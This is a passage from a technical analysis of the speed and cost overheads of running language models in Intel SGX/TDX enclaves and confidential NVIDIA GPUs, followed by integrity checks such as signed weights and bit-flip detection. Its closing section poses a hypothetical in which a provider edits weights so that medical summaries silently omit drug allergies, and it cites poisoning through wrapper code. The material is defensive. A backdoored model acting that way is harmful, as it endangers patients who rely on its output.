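At one minute per token, a 400-token summary of a medical letter would take almost seven hours. A server could share each pass through the weights among several users, but each would still wait just as long.

The machine also has to move a page out to make room for each page it brings in. Kumar, Panda and Sarangi (2022), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX*, measured an average of 12,000 cycles to move a page out, which could add another 12 seconds per token. They also found that the number of pages moved out jumped about a hundredfold once a program outgrew the EPC.

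The estimate of a minute per token is rough, but a direct measurement suggests it is about right. Liu and colleagues ran a simple program that read 1 gigabyte of data in order, much as a model reads its weights, and it was about 46 times slower inside an enclave than outside. At that ratio, a pass through the 14-gigabyte model that takes a minute inside would take a little over a second outside.

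Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the delay by having the operating system load pages before the program needed them. This improved the simple program's performance by 18.6%. Preloading can't help much more, because the hardware loads only one page at a time and the loading instruction accounts for most of the cycles. For the 14-gigabyte model, that instruction alone would take 43 seconds per token.

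Intel's newer servers have weaker physical protection but far more EPC, so a 14-gigabyte model loads once and stays there. However, *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (Dong and Wang, 2025) still uses the old limit, giving SGX's memory capacity as about 1 gigabyte.

Some models are too big even for the newer enclaves. Intel's specification for the Xeon Gold 6530, a fifth-generation server processor, lists a default maximum EPC of 128 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights needs 140 gigabytes and would not fit, though it would at 8 bits per weight. The largest two-processor machines have 1 terabyte of EPC. A model with a trillion weights would fill all of it even at 8 bits per weight, leaving no room for the program or the user's text. Running out of EPC still slows programs severely on these servers. *DuckDB-SGX2* (2024), which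 tested a database in server SGX, describes the result as "performance disasters".

### Why generating text depends on memory speed

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights.

Memory limits a program's speed when its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it does for each byte it reads, is too low to keep the processor busy. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) works out the intensity for a single token. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and n columns by a list of n numbers takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2mn operations. With 4-bit weights, the matrix occupies 0.5mn bytes, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte. With 16-bit weights, it is 1. The processor in this example can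 do 20 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it spends most of its time waiting for weights.

The time to produce a token during decode is therefore roughly:

time per token ≈ size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

The Xeon Gold 6530 has eight memory channels, which together can deliver at most about 307 gigabytes per second. Reading the 14-gigabyte model from memory therefore takes at least 46 milliseconds per token, which limits output to at most 22 tokens per second, however fast the processor can multiply.

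Measurements follow this pattern. *Confidential LLM Inference* found that 8-bit weights almost halved the time per token compared with 16-bit weights. In *Confidential and Efficient Implementation of Lightweight Large Language Models*, Feng, Dong and Wang ran small models under Intel TDX and reported that 4-bit weights took up 70% less storage than 16-bit ones and tripled the speed.

Memory encryption delays each read that the processor's cache cannot serve. *TME-Box* (2024) measured a delay of at most 6.8 nanoseconds for Intel's memory encryption with integrity checks. A 14-gigabyte model occupies about 219 million lines of memory. If the processor fetched them one after another, the delays would total up to 1.5 seconds per token. In practice, most of the delays overlap. Many cores request many lines at the same time, and the processor can request weights early because the model reads them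 in a predictable order.

### How batching lowers the relative cost

A server can process several users' requests together, which is called batching. With 64 requests in a batch, the processor reads each weight once and uses it 64 times, so the intensity for 16-bit weights rises from 1 operation per byte to 64. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason services designed for high throughput use large batches. Once the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, the processor can fetch and decrypt the next weights while it calculates, so the extra memory delay adds less to the total time. Prefill benefits in the same way because it applies each weight to all the prompt's tokens together.

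Batching helps less when conversations are long. All users share the weights, but each has a separate key-value cache, which the model also reads for every token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates the effect for Llama-3-70B on an H100 GPU. The model uses each cached number for eight queries, which gives 8 operations per byte with 16-bit numbers, however many users the server has. For the weights, arithmetic would replace memory reads as the bottleneck at a batch of about 295 users. At that batch size, however, the model reads more data from the caches than from the weights once each conversation reaches about 1,400 tokens. These figures are for a GPU, but a CPU has to read the caches in the same way.

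Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design and use only some of their weights for each token. They read less memory per token than dense models of the same size, so memory protection should delay each token less, but all their weights still have to fit in the enclave.

### Measurements on one processor

*Confidential LLM Inference* tested Llama 2 inside SGX and TDX on a server with two Xeon Gold 6530 processors. The researchers first used only one processor to keep the basic comparison simple. They gave the model prompts of 1,024 tokens and had it generate 128. They ran it with Intel's extension to PyTorch, the fastest option they tried, and used Gramine for SGX.

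| Set-up | Baseline | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | No virtual machine | 1.8% to 5.4% |
| SGX | No virtual machine | 4.8% to 6.2% |
| TDX | No virtual machine | 5.5% to 10.7% |
| TDX | Ordinary virtual machine | 3.0% to 7.0% |

TDX was slower than SGX mainly because it runs a whole virtual machine, which adds time even without any protection. The security features themselves slowed both by similar amounts. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, points out that most rented machines are already virtual, so a cloud customer switching to TDX would notice only the smaller difference in the last row. Tests of five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights gave overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%.

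The researchers excluded about 0.6% of the tokens from these figures as outliers, which they attribute to variation in memory encryption. A user might therefore notice an occasional pause that the ranges don't include.

To find the source of the overhead, the researchers timed each part of the model under TDX. Attention and one of the large multiplications in each layer added the most time, and both move a lot of data. This suggests that memory encryption is a major cause, as expected from the second premise.

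Larger batches reduced the overhead, as predicted. On a faster server with Xeon Platinum 8580 processors, TDX's overhead for 8-bit weights fell from 9–11% with small batches to 6% or less at a batch size of 64. For 16-bit weights it fell from 7–10% to 4–7%, with a low of 2% at a batch size of 64. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to 2,048 tokens. Beyond that it rose again, because the key-value cache had grown too large for the processor's own cache and memory became the bottleneck again.

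Both types of server have Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), processor instructions for multiplying blocks of a matrix. With 16-bit weights, AMX made large batches several times faster but small batches only 1% to 4% faster, which makes sense if the processor spends most of its time on small batches waiting for memory. AMX also reduced TDX's overhead by up to 30% for latency and up to 2% for throughput. This is surprising, because faster arithmetic should leave memory delays as a larger share of the time. The researchers attribute the reduction to less traffic between processors, which is plausible because they measured latency on two processors and throughput on one.

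Turning AMX off raised the latency overhead to as much as 1,700% for 8-bit weights. Intel's software had no 8-bit version for the processor's older instructions, so the model fell back on very slow code, a problem that has little to do with TEEs.

### Why databases can lose more

*Polars inside Intel SGX2 Enclaves* (2026) ran a standard set of database queries and found that they took about 1.5 times as long inside an enclave, so an overhead of about 5% is not typical of server SGX. A database may therefore slow down more than a language model, even though the model is a much larger program.

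The difference probably comes from how the two programs use memory and the operating system. *DuckDB-SGX2* attributes much of a database's overhead to reads scattered unpredictably across memory, whereas a language model mostly reads its weights in order. The database also crossed the enclave's boundary hundreds of thousands of times per query, and Kumar and colleagues cite 17,000 cycles as typical for a call into an enclave. A language model rarely needs to cross the boundary because it does not use the disk or the network while calculating.

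The hospital might want its model to look up similar cases in a database before answering. *Confidential LLM Inference* tested this type of search under TDX, with the database inside the protected machine, and measured an overhead of 6% to 7%. Adding the search is therefore unlikely to change the hospital's decision, although the overhead may differ under SGX.

### Intel's part in the evidence

Intel, which sells both SGX and TDX, supported *Confidential LLM Inference* and supplied hardware for it. Four of the 2024 version's six authors worked at Intel Labs. The low overheads also depend on careful tuning with Intel's software, so a less experienced team should expect higher ones.

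The measurements are still worth taking seriously. The researchers published their configuration so that others can repeat the tests, and they reported results unfavourable to Intel's products, mostly from servers with two processors.

### Spreading a model over two processors

In a two-processor server, each processor takes longer to read the other's memory than its own, even without a TEE, so operating systems try to keep data next to the processor that uses it. Johnson and colleagues describe how SGX encrypts and checks traffic on the link between processors, which adds to the delay.

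In *Confidential LLM Inference*, using both processors raised TDX's overhead to between 12.1% and 23.8%, and SGX's to as much as 230%, which more than tripled the running time. The researchers blame this mostly on poor memory placement. SGX presents protected memory as a single pool, so the operating system may put the entire model next to one processor and force the other to fetch every weight over the link between them. TDX's driver ignored the researchers' instructions about where to place the memory.

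Another of their tests supports this explanation. Sub-NUMA clustering, an option on Intel processors, divides a single processor's memory into zones and normally speeds up machine learning. The TEE drivers did not support these zones, and turning the option on raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%. The 5% figure matches the results for one processor, where no data crosses the encrypted link, so encrypting the link probably did not cause the increase.

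Virtual machines can have the same problem without a TEE. *Performance analysis of mdx II* (2025) describes a research cloud where a virtual machine occupying a whole two-processor server had 22% less memory throughput than a similar server without virtualisation. Traffic between the processors caused much of the loss.

TDX was also slower because it used smaller memory pages. A processor keeps a small table of recent address translations, and larger pages let that table cover more memory. TDX used 2-megabyte pages even when the researchers had set aside 1-gigabyte ones, and the smaller pages made the model 3.2% to 5.2% slower. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine that also used 2-megabyte pages, TDX had an overhead of only 4% to 10% on two processors.

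The third premise is therefore true, but it does not explain most of the slowdown. Better drivers could place memory properly without hardware changes. Nobody has measured how much overhead the link's encryption would still add after that fix.

Until the drivers improve, a service can avoid the problem by running a separate copy of the model on each processor, if one copy fits. A model with 70 billion weights would fit in the default EPC of a Xeon Gold 6530 if each weight had 8 bits. It would still be slow, because reading 70 gigabytes at 307 gigabytes per second takes 228 milliseconds, and *Confidential LLM Inference* sets the limit for acceptable service at 200 milliseconds per word, about the speed at which people read. The 16-bit version spread over two processors has twice as much data and twice the bandwidth, so its minimum time is the same, and it exceeded the limit in the tests.

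### Giving up the GPU

Dong and Wang tested versions of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They ran each version on a GPU without a TEE, on a CPU in an ordinary software container, and on a CPU in a TDX virtual machine. Their server had the same Xeon Gold 6530 processors as the main server in *Confidential LLM Inference*. The table gives the speeds in tokens per second.

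| Model size | GPU, no TEE | CPU, no TEE | CPU with TDX | GPU speed ÷ TDX speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 202.9 | 10.3 | 25.7 | 7.9 |
| 7 billion | 117.0 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 18.2 |
| 14 billion | 69.1 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 20.1 |

Dong and Wang report that the GPU was on average 12 times as fast as the CPU with TDX, but this figure seems to contain a mistake. For the largest model, they give the ratio as 9.7, which is the GPU's speed relative to the CPU without TDX. Their own measurements give 20.1 with TDX, which raises the average to about 15.

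The results for the CPU alone are harder to interpret. With the smallest model, the CPU was 2.5 times faster with TDX than without it. Memory encryption cannot speed up a calculation, so the container and the virtual machine probably used the processors differently, although Dong and Wang suggest that TDX may run code more efficiently. Feng and colleagues, from the same group, later reported that small models ran nearly four times faster on the CPU with TDX than without it, which suggests that their baseline had a similar problem.

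TDX halved the speed of the largest model, a far bigger loss than *Confidential LLM Inference* found on the same type of processor. Dong and Wang limited the virtual machine to 32 cores for the comparison in the table, but that limit probably doesn't explain the loss, since the largest model was no faster with 62. Poor memory placement could explain why the extra cores didn't help, since each processor has only 32.

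Dong and Wang may also have made the CPU look slower than necessary by using Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally. When *Confidential LLM Inference* compared several frameworks on the CPU, one widely used option took twice as long as Intel's extension to PyTorch. Dong and Wang also do not say which GPU they used. Their study is good evidence that a GPU is many times faster, but the factor would be different with another GPU or better-tuned software.

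Dong and Wang wrote that TDX did not yet fully support GPUs inside the protected boundary. That has changed. *EnclaveX* ran a language model in a TDX virtual machine connected to an NVIDIA H200 in confidential mode. The fourth premise therefore no longer holds for TDX, though it still holds for SGX. A TDX customer can still choose to use only the processor, for instance to avoid trusting NVIDIA, but the loss of speed then comes from that choice.

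### From 5% to a factor of 12

As with Occlumency, the size of the slowdown depends heavily on the baseline.

| Protected set-up | Baseline | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | Same processor, no TEE | About 5% to 6% |
| TDX, two processors | Same processors, no TEE | 12% to 24% |
| SGX, two processors | Same processors, no TEE | Up to 230% |
| TDX, CPU only | GPU, no TEE | Published average of 12 times, corrected to 15 |
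| Original SGX, reading 1 gigabyte | Same processor, no TEE | About 46 times |

On the original SGX, paging alone made a large language model unusable. On a current server, paging affects only models that are too big for the enclave page cache. A dense model still has to read all its weights for each token, but protecting those reads adds only a few per cent of overhead. Using two processors can add much more, mostly because of software that Intel could improve.

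The overhead is therefore not "especially large" for a language model that fits on one modern processor, compared with running it on the same processor without a TEE. A database can slow down more by that measure. The overhead is especially large for a service that would otherwise use a GPU, but most of that slowdown comes from using a CPU rather than from the TEE.

Suppose the hospital uses a model with 14 billion 16-bit weights, which fits easily in the EPC of a Xeon Gold 6530. After the model has read a letter, the processor needs at least 36 seconds to write a 400-token summary, and SGX adds about 2 seconds. At the speed Dong and Wang measured for a model of that size, an unprotected GPU would finish in about 6 seconds. If the hospital summarises its letters overnight, the extra time may not matter. If a doctor is waiting for each summary, moving to a GPU would save about 30 seconds,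 compared with 2 seconds for removing the enclave.

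## What confidential GPUs cost for large language models

A confidential GPU protects the hospital's model from the host and is still much faster than an SGX server. In studies, this protection reduced the GPU's throughput by anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%. Most of this variation comes from how the software sends work and data to the GPU, not from the calculation itself.

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They therefore have an interest in reporting low overheads, but their method is careful. They ran every test with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and model files, so that only the GPUs' confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection differed. They also restarted the machine before each run, because earlier programs can leave a confidential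 GPU in a state that slows it down. An early run without a restart showed an overhead of 16% for a workload whose true overhead was 2%.

### Arithmetic costs almost nothing

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, timed matrix multiplication on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, and found that it ran at 99.8% of normal speed in confidential mode. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. Such a small slowdown fits a design that blocks access to GPU memory instead of encrypting it. But one test of memory speed ran 9% slower, and Yin and Wang don't explain why.

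Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use either. Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's memory, less than half a per cent of the total.

Confidential mode adds time whenever something enters or leaves the GPU. Each command from the processor takes a roughly fixed amount of extra time, and data moving between GPUs takes extra time in proportion to its size.

### The cost per command

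A GPU waits for the processor to send it commands, such as one to multiply two matrices. In confidential mode, these commands travel over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, an increase of about 12. When all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential group, the time per command rose to about 31 microseconds, so they treat the 12-microsecond increase as a minimum.

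To see what this does to a language model, they wrote a small program that imitates one producing tokens for eight users at once. Each step runs five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers, plus a final multiplication, for a total of 181 commands. In one version, the processor sent every command separately. In the other, it used a CUDA graph, an NVIDIA software feature that records a sequence of commands once and then replays all of it with a single command.

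| How the processor sends the commands | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| As one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in both rows, so nearly all the slowdown in the first row comes from sending commands.

However, 181 commands at 12 microseconds each account for only 2.2 milliseconds of the measured 3.7-millisecond difference. Asad and Grunseid do not explain the other 1.5. Copying the chosen token back to the processor can't explain it, because the graph version also does that and lost only 0.09 milliseconds in total. The measured difference works out at about 20.5 microseconds per command, between their figures of 12 and 31. Perhaps a real matrix multiplication takes longer to send than the command they timed on its own.

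Asad and Grunseid also tested the rule on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. With a 9-billion-weight model and eight requests at a time, each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer in confidential mode, and throughput fell by a third. vLLM was already using graphs, but it splits them at every attention layer. Dividing the 2.28 milliseconds by 12 microseconds per command gives about 185 commands, which they say is exactly the number of pieces the graphs are split into. This match is less convincing because the same rule underestimated the slowdown in their own test program by about 40%.

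### Why stock software can lose a third of its speed

The largest losses on a single GPU come from the GPU sitting idle between steps. After each step, the GPU copies the new tokens back to the processor. Serving software usually prepares the next step during this copy, so the GPU never has to wait. In confidential mode, the processor's request for a copy doesn't return until the copy has finished, so the processor can't prepare the next step in the meantime and the GPU has to wait for it.

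Asad and Grunseid measured this with SGLang, another popular serving program, and the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B. Throughput fell by 34% to 39%, and at the highest load the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. They then tested a 120-billion-weight Nemotron model whose design forces the software to finish one step before it prepares the next. There was no overlap between steps to lose, so throughput fell by only 1.7% to 2.8%.

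The fix is to have a separate thread wait for the copy. On one GPU this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which Asad and Grunseid say matches normal mode. With this and other patches, a 72-billion-weight model lost less than 1% across a range of loads, though it still lost 6.5% with one combination of long prompts and long answers. The figure of under 1% somewhat overstates the patches' benefit, because a large model takes longer over each step, so a fixed delay would be a small share of its time even without them.

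Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, another seller of confidential computing, also blame lost overlap. In their main test, confidential mode cut throughput by 26% when vLLM served a 27-billion-weight model to 128 simultaneous users on a B300. They found that sending commands separately slowed the GPU equally with and without confidential mode, which contradicts the 2.41 in the table. They instead traced nearly all the lost time to 1,138 small copies to the GPU, each of which took 44 times longer than usual. They put the fixed set-up time for such a copy at about 330 microseconds, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured 3 to 6 microseconds for encrypting a small transfer.

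Yin and Wang's explanation is also incomplete. The copies took about 1,390 microseconds each, four times the supposed set-up time. A patch that reused memory for some of these copies instead of allocating it each time brought no improvement. The profiler may have counted time that the copies spent waiting for other work. NVIDIA supports Asad and Grunseid's view, saying that the delay in submitting work is often the larger factor for inference. The question is hard to settle because NVIDIA disables detailed GPU timing in confidential mode to stop secrets from leaking through it.

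What did help in Yin and Wang's tests was a single setting that turns overlap off:

| vLLM on a B300 | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

With overlap off, confidential mode was only about 1% slower than normal mode, so an extra 12 microseconds per command can have added little to the total time, at least with 128 users. A step with that many users takes about 27 milliseconds, so the processor probably has time to send commands while the GPU is still working on earlier ones. With eight users, a step takes less than 5 milliseconds, and the GPU's work hides much less of the delay.

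With overlap turned off, confidential mode still performs 9% worse than the best normal set-up, because losing the overlap itself reduces performance. Yin and Wang's version of the separate thread recovered more, but they ran that test only once on the B300 before they had to return the hardware.

### Results on the H100 and H200

Overheads on the older Hopper GPUs vary almost as widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* tested Llama 2 7B on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an ordinary Azure machine of the same type for comparison. Throughput fell by 4.4% to 7.5%, with smaller drops for larger batches and longer prompts. The researchers attribute the overhead to sending commands and to transfers between the processor and the GPU.

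Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, found larger losses on Google's cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. In confidential mode, users waited 22% longer for the first token from Mistral-7B and 28% longer from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Throughput fell by 15% and 17% respectively. The paper reports these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential throughput instead of the normal throughput. Qwen3-30B-A3B also reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, while in normal mode its throughput kept rising until about 40.

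Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity, though they did not profile the system to find the cause. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B. A fixed delay per command would slow such a model proportionally more. Yin and Wang saw the same pattern on the B300, where two mixture-of-experts models lost 25% and 28%, while two dense models of similar total size lost 13% and 14%.

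*EnclaveX* reports the highest overheads for Hopper GPUs. On an H200 running Llama 3.1 8B, the time between tokens rose by 74% with one request at a time and by 35% with 64 concurrent requests. Its throughput overheads of 63% and 35% seem to be percentages of the speed in confidential mode, since they would otherwise contradict these times. If so, throughput fell by about 39% and 26%. The overhead came from confidential mode itself, and the application-level protection that *EnclaveX* adds had no measurable effect on speed.

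| Study | GPU | Model and set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| *EnclaveX* | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 26% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, stock software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Usually under 1% |
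| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, overlap on | 13% to 26% |

*EnclaveX* and *Confidential LLM Inference* reported different overheads, though both used small Llama models. *EnclaveX* used 8-bit weights on a GPU with faster memory, which shortens each step and makes the same delay a larger share of it. Yin and Wang observed this effect between two Blackwell GPUs. A workload that lost about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26% on the B300, though they had to use different versions of vLLM. The overhead may therefore grow as GPUs get faster, unless the software or the link to the processor improves too.

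Even the worst of these results would be tolerable for the hospital. If the time between tokens rose by 74%, a summary that takes about 6 seconds on an unprotected GPU would take about 10, compared with 38 in an SGX enclave. With well-configured software, the protection would add a fraction of a second. In *EnclaveX*, attesting the virtual machine and the GPU took about 1.2 seconds, but the hospital would do that when it connects, not for every letter.

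Price might matter more than speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* used cloud rental prices to estimate the cost of producing a million tokens. With small batches, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX, but the two cost the same at a batch size of 128. A hospital that summarises a few letters at a time overnight might reasonably stay with the CPU.

### Loading weights and moving caches

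The encrypted link between processor and GPU has much less bandwidth than the normal one. On the B300, a single program could send data to the GPU at 11 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 55 in normal mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 on the B200. They found that only one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so adding threads doesn't help.

At 10 gigabytes per second, a one-time load of the hospital's 28-gigabyte model would take about 3 seconds. In practice, loading can take far longer: vLLM's default method took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 59 gibibytes, onto a confidential B300. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several GPU sessions in advance and sending the weights through them in parallel. Both times are for confidential mode, so the 34-fold slowdown they report in their abstract reflects how much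 better software sped up loading, not how much confidential mode slowed it.

A service that often moves data across this link is slowed down each time. Some services store the key-value caches of idle conversations in the processor's memory and restore them when the user returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the wait for the first token after a restore rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning overlap off reduced it to 413 milliseconds.

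### The cost per byte between GPUs

Encrypting NVLink traffic adds further overhead when a model runs on several B200s. Asad and Grunseid measured this on four GPUs and found that direct transfers lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth. The combined operations that language models rely on lost less than 18%. All-reduce, in which every GPU receives the sum of all the GPUs' results, fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is a 16% loss, although the paper prints it as 10%. Very small messages slowed the most, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

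How much of this overhead a user notices depends on how the model is split across the GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, so the GPUs have to combine their results in every layer. If a model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 16-bit numbers, each GPU contributes about 16 kilobytes per token to every exchange. With one exchange per layer, each GPU contributes about 1.3 megabytes of data to be encrypted for a single new token and 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt.

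Asad and Grunseid's results for MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, fit this. They gave it 1,024-token prompts, 32 at a time, on eight GPUs with patched software:

| Length of the answer | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

These figures come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. When the last test was repeated five times in each of two sessions, the loss was 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in the other. On four GPUs, the loss was 1.5% and throughput was 94% of the eight-GPU figure, because fewer GPUs take part in each exchange.

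Their headline figure of 1% to 3% therefore applies to patched software and long answers. A hospital using this model for 400-token summaries would be between the first two rows of the table and should expect to lose 10% to 14%.

Dividing a model differently can avoid much of this traffic. With some tensor parallelism, MiniMax-M2.7's overhead rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Asad and Grunseid also ran a 397-billion-weight Qwen model without tensor parallelism, placing different experts on different GPUs, and its overhead fell from 11% to 2% over the same range. The two models differ in other ways, but the opposite trends fit the explanation.

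NVIDIA tested the same Qwen model on a B300 server and advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its table shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, with a median of 3.5%, so 98% is close to the best case. The baseline ran without an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs, which may have made the losses look smaller. NVIDIA sells the hardware and published these results itself, but its findings broadly agree with Asad and Grunseid's.

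Model size affects the overhead per command and the overhead per byte differently. A larger model needs more commands because it has more layers, but those layers are also wider, so each command gives the GPU more work. The fixed delay per command therefore usually takes up a smaller share of the total time, except in mixture-of-experts models that do little work per command. A model that fits on one GPU needs no encrypted traffic between GPUs. Beyond that size, the traffic grows with the number and width of the layers, and larger batches don't reduce the overhead per byte.

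### Training

GPUs exchange far more data during training than when answering questions. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s. Confidential mode lengthened each training step of a 41-billion-weight dense model from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%, and each step of a mixture-of-experts model of similar size by 11%. With 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown for the dense model was 24%.

They attribute all of this to encrypted communication. Lower bandwidth alone can't explain the 24% result. The largest bandwidth loss they measured was 18%, which would lengthen a step by at most 22% even if the GPUs did nothing but exchange data. Delays on small messages or commands probably account for the rest.

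An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a far larger slowdown in data-parallel training. In this method, every GPU trains a complete copy of the model on different examples, and the GPUs then add up their gradients so that all the copies receive the same update. With protection, training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. On eight GPUs, it took 16 times as long on average.

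The slowdown came from repeated encryption and decryption. The GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a ring. With n GPUs, each exchange takes 2(n − 1) rounds. In every round, each GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives, so it performs 4(n − 1) operations per exchange. PyTorch, the training software, splits GPT-2-XL's gradients into 142 exchanges so that it can send some while it calculates others. With four GPUs, each performs 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations in every training step. When Lee and colleagues made PyTorch send fewer, larger pieces, the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

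These figures come from programs that Lee and colleagues wrote to encrypt and authenticate data on the GPUs' general-purpose cores, not from NVIDIA's own encryption between GPUs. NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported this kind of training. The programs' training times agreed to within 16% with those on a real confidential H100, but this check used a single GPU, so it couldn't show whether they reproduced the slowdown from encrypting data between GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, looked for earlier public measurements with several Hopper GPUs and found only one paper, which used an emulated driver.

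The B200 encrypts NVLink traffic in dedicated hardware, which explains most of the difference between a 41-fold slowdown and one of 11% to 13%. The workloads also differed, because Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on one example per GPU at a time, which left very little arithmetic to overlap with communication. When two GPUs divided the model's weights between them instead of each keeping a full copy, the same emulated encryption added only 21%. Their results are a good reason to be cautious about encryption in software, but they don't predict how much encryption slows training on current hardware.

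The H100's eight-GPU mode avoids the cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs, because it leaves NVLink unencrypted.

### Models spread over many machines

Every measurement above comes from a single server. Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion weights at 8 bits each, with some room left for users' caches. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model would need a second server, and companies train their largest models on thousands of GPUs.

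Nobody has published a measurement of confidential GPUs running or training a language model across several servers. Asad and Grunseid left this out of their tests but explain why it is likely to be slow. Normally a network card can read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU. It crosses the slow encrypted link between GPU and processor twice, once in each server.

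*Confidential LLM Inference* cites earlier work that put the resulting speed at about 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. At those speeds, the 1.3 gigabytes of partial results for a 1,000-token prompt would take 0.43 seconds to send instead of 0.03. The network traffic also needs its own encryption, which the same paper reports can add as much as 90% overhead. Some large services use separate servers for prefill and decode, so they would have to send every user's key-value cache over this route.

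Two hardware changes could reduce the problem. Trusted I/O would let network cards and GPUs exchange data directly inside the protected boundary, but both devices and the server have to support it. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs over NVLink, so a much larger model could run without using the network. Asad and Grunseid's figures for eight GPUs may not apply to 72, because the overhead doubled in their tests when they went from four GPUs to eight.

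## Other ways to show that a model was not altered

Confidential GPUs can run many language models at close to normal speed, but an operator who opens the server can still extract a signing key and forge an attestation. Several other methods need no special hardware in the server. To compare them, suppose the hospital's provider owns the machine, has root access and has edited some weights in one layer. The model now leaves drug allergies out of one summary in a hundred and otherwise works normally.

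### Signed weights and records of origin

A signature on a model's files shows who published them and reveals any later change. Publishers can sign through Sigstore, so they do not have to guard a signing key for years. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes it, the publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as a GitHub account, and receives a short-lived certificate. The publisher then signs the files, and a public log records the signature. The log shows who signed a model but not which website distributed it. Another framework, SLSA, covers how files are built, from a basic record at level 1 to isolated builds and two-person review at level 4.

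Checking a signature takes little time. A processor that hashes 2 gigabytes per second would hash the hospital's 28-gigabyte model in 14 seconds. The chance that altered weights would have the same hash is negligible.

In practice, signatures fail because publishers leave files unsigned or nobody checks the signatures. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and wrapper code around a model, which publishers often don't sign. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before running the model blocks the attack. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the services that download them still have to enforce the check manually. Red Hat distributes an add-on for Kubernetes that checks a model's signature before the model starts.

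### Detecting flipped bits

A signature check happens once, when the model loads. To catch later changes, an operator can keep testing the copy in memory. *LM-Fix* (2025) does this by giving the model a fixed test input, having it generate one token, and comparing the output of a chosen layer with a stored reference. It detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all cases where several bits had flipped. With a test input of length 200, the overhead was about 1% to 7.7%, depending on the model. Repairing the damage was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

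Most of the bit flips that LM-Fix missed may be harmless, since flipping a low-order bit barely changes a weight. Hashing all the weights would catch those flips too, but not errors in the arithmetic, which LM-Fix can detect.

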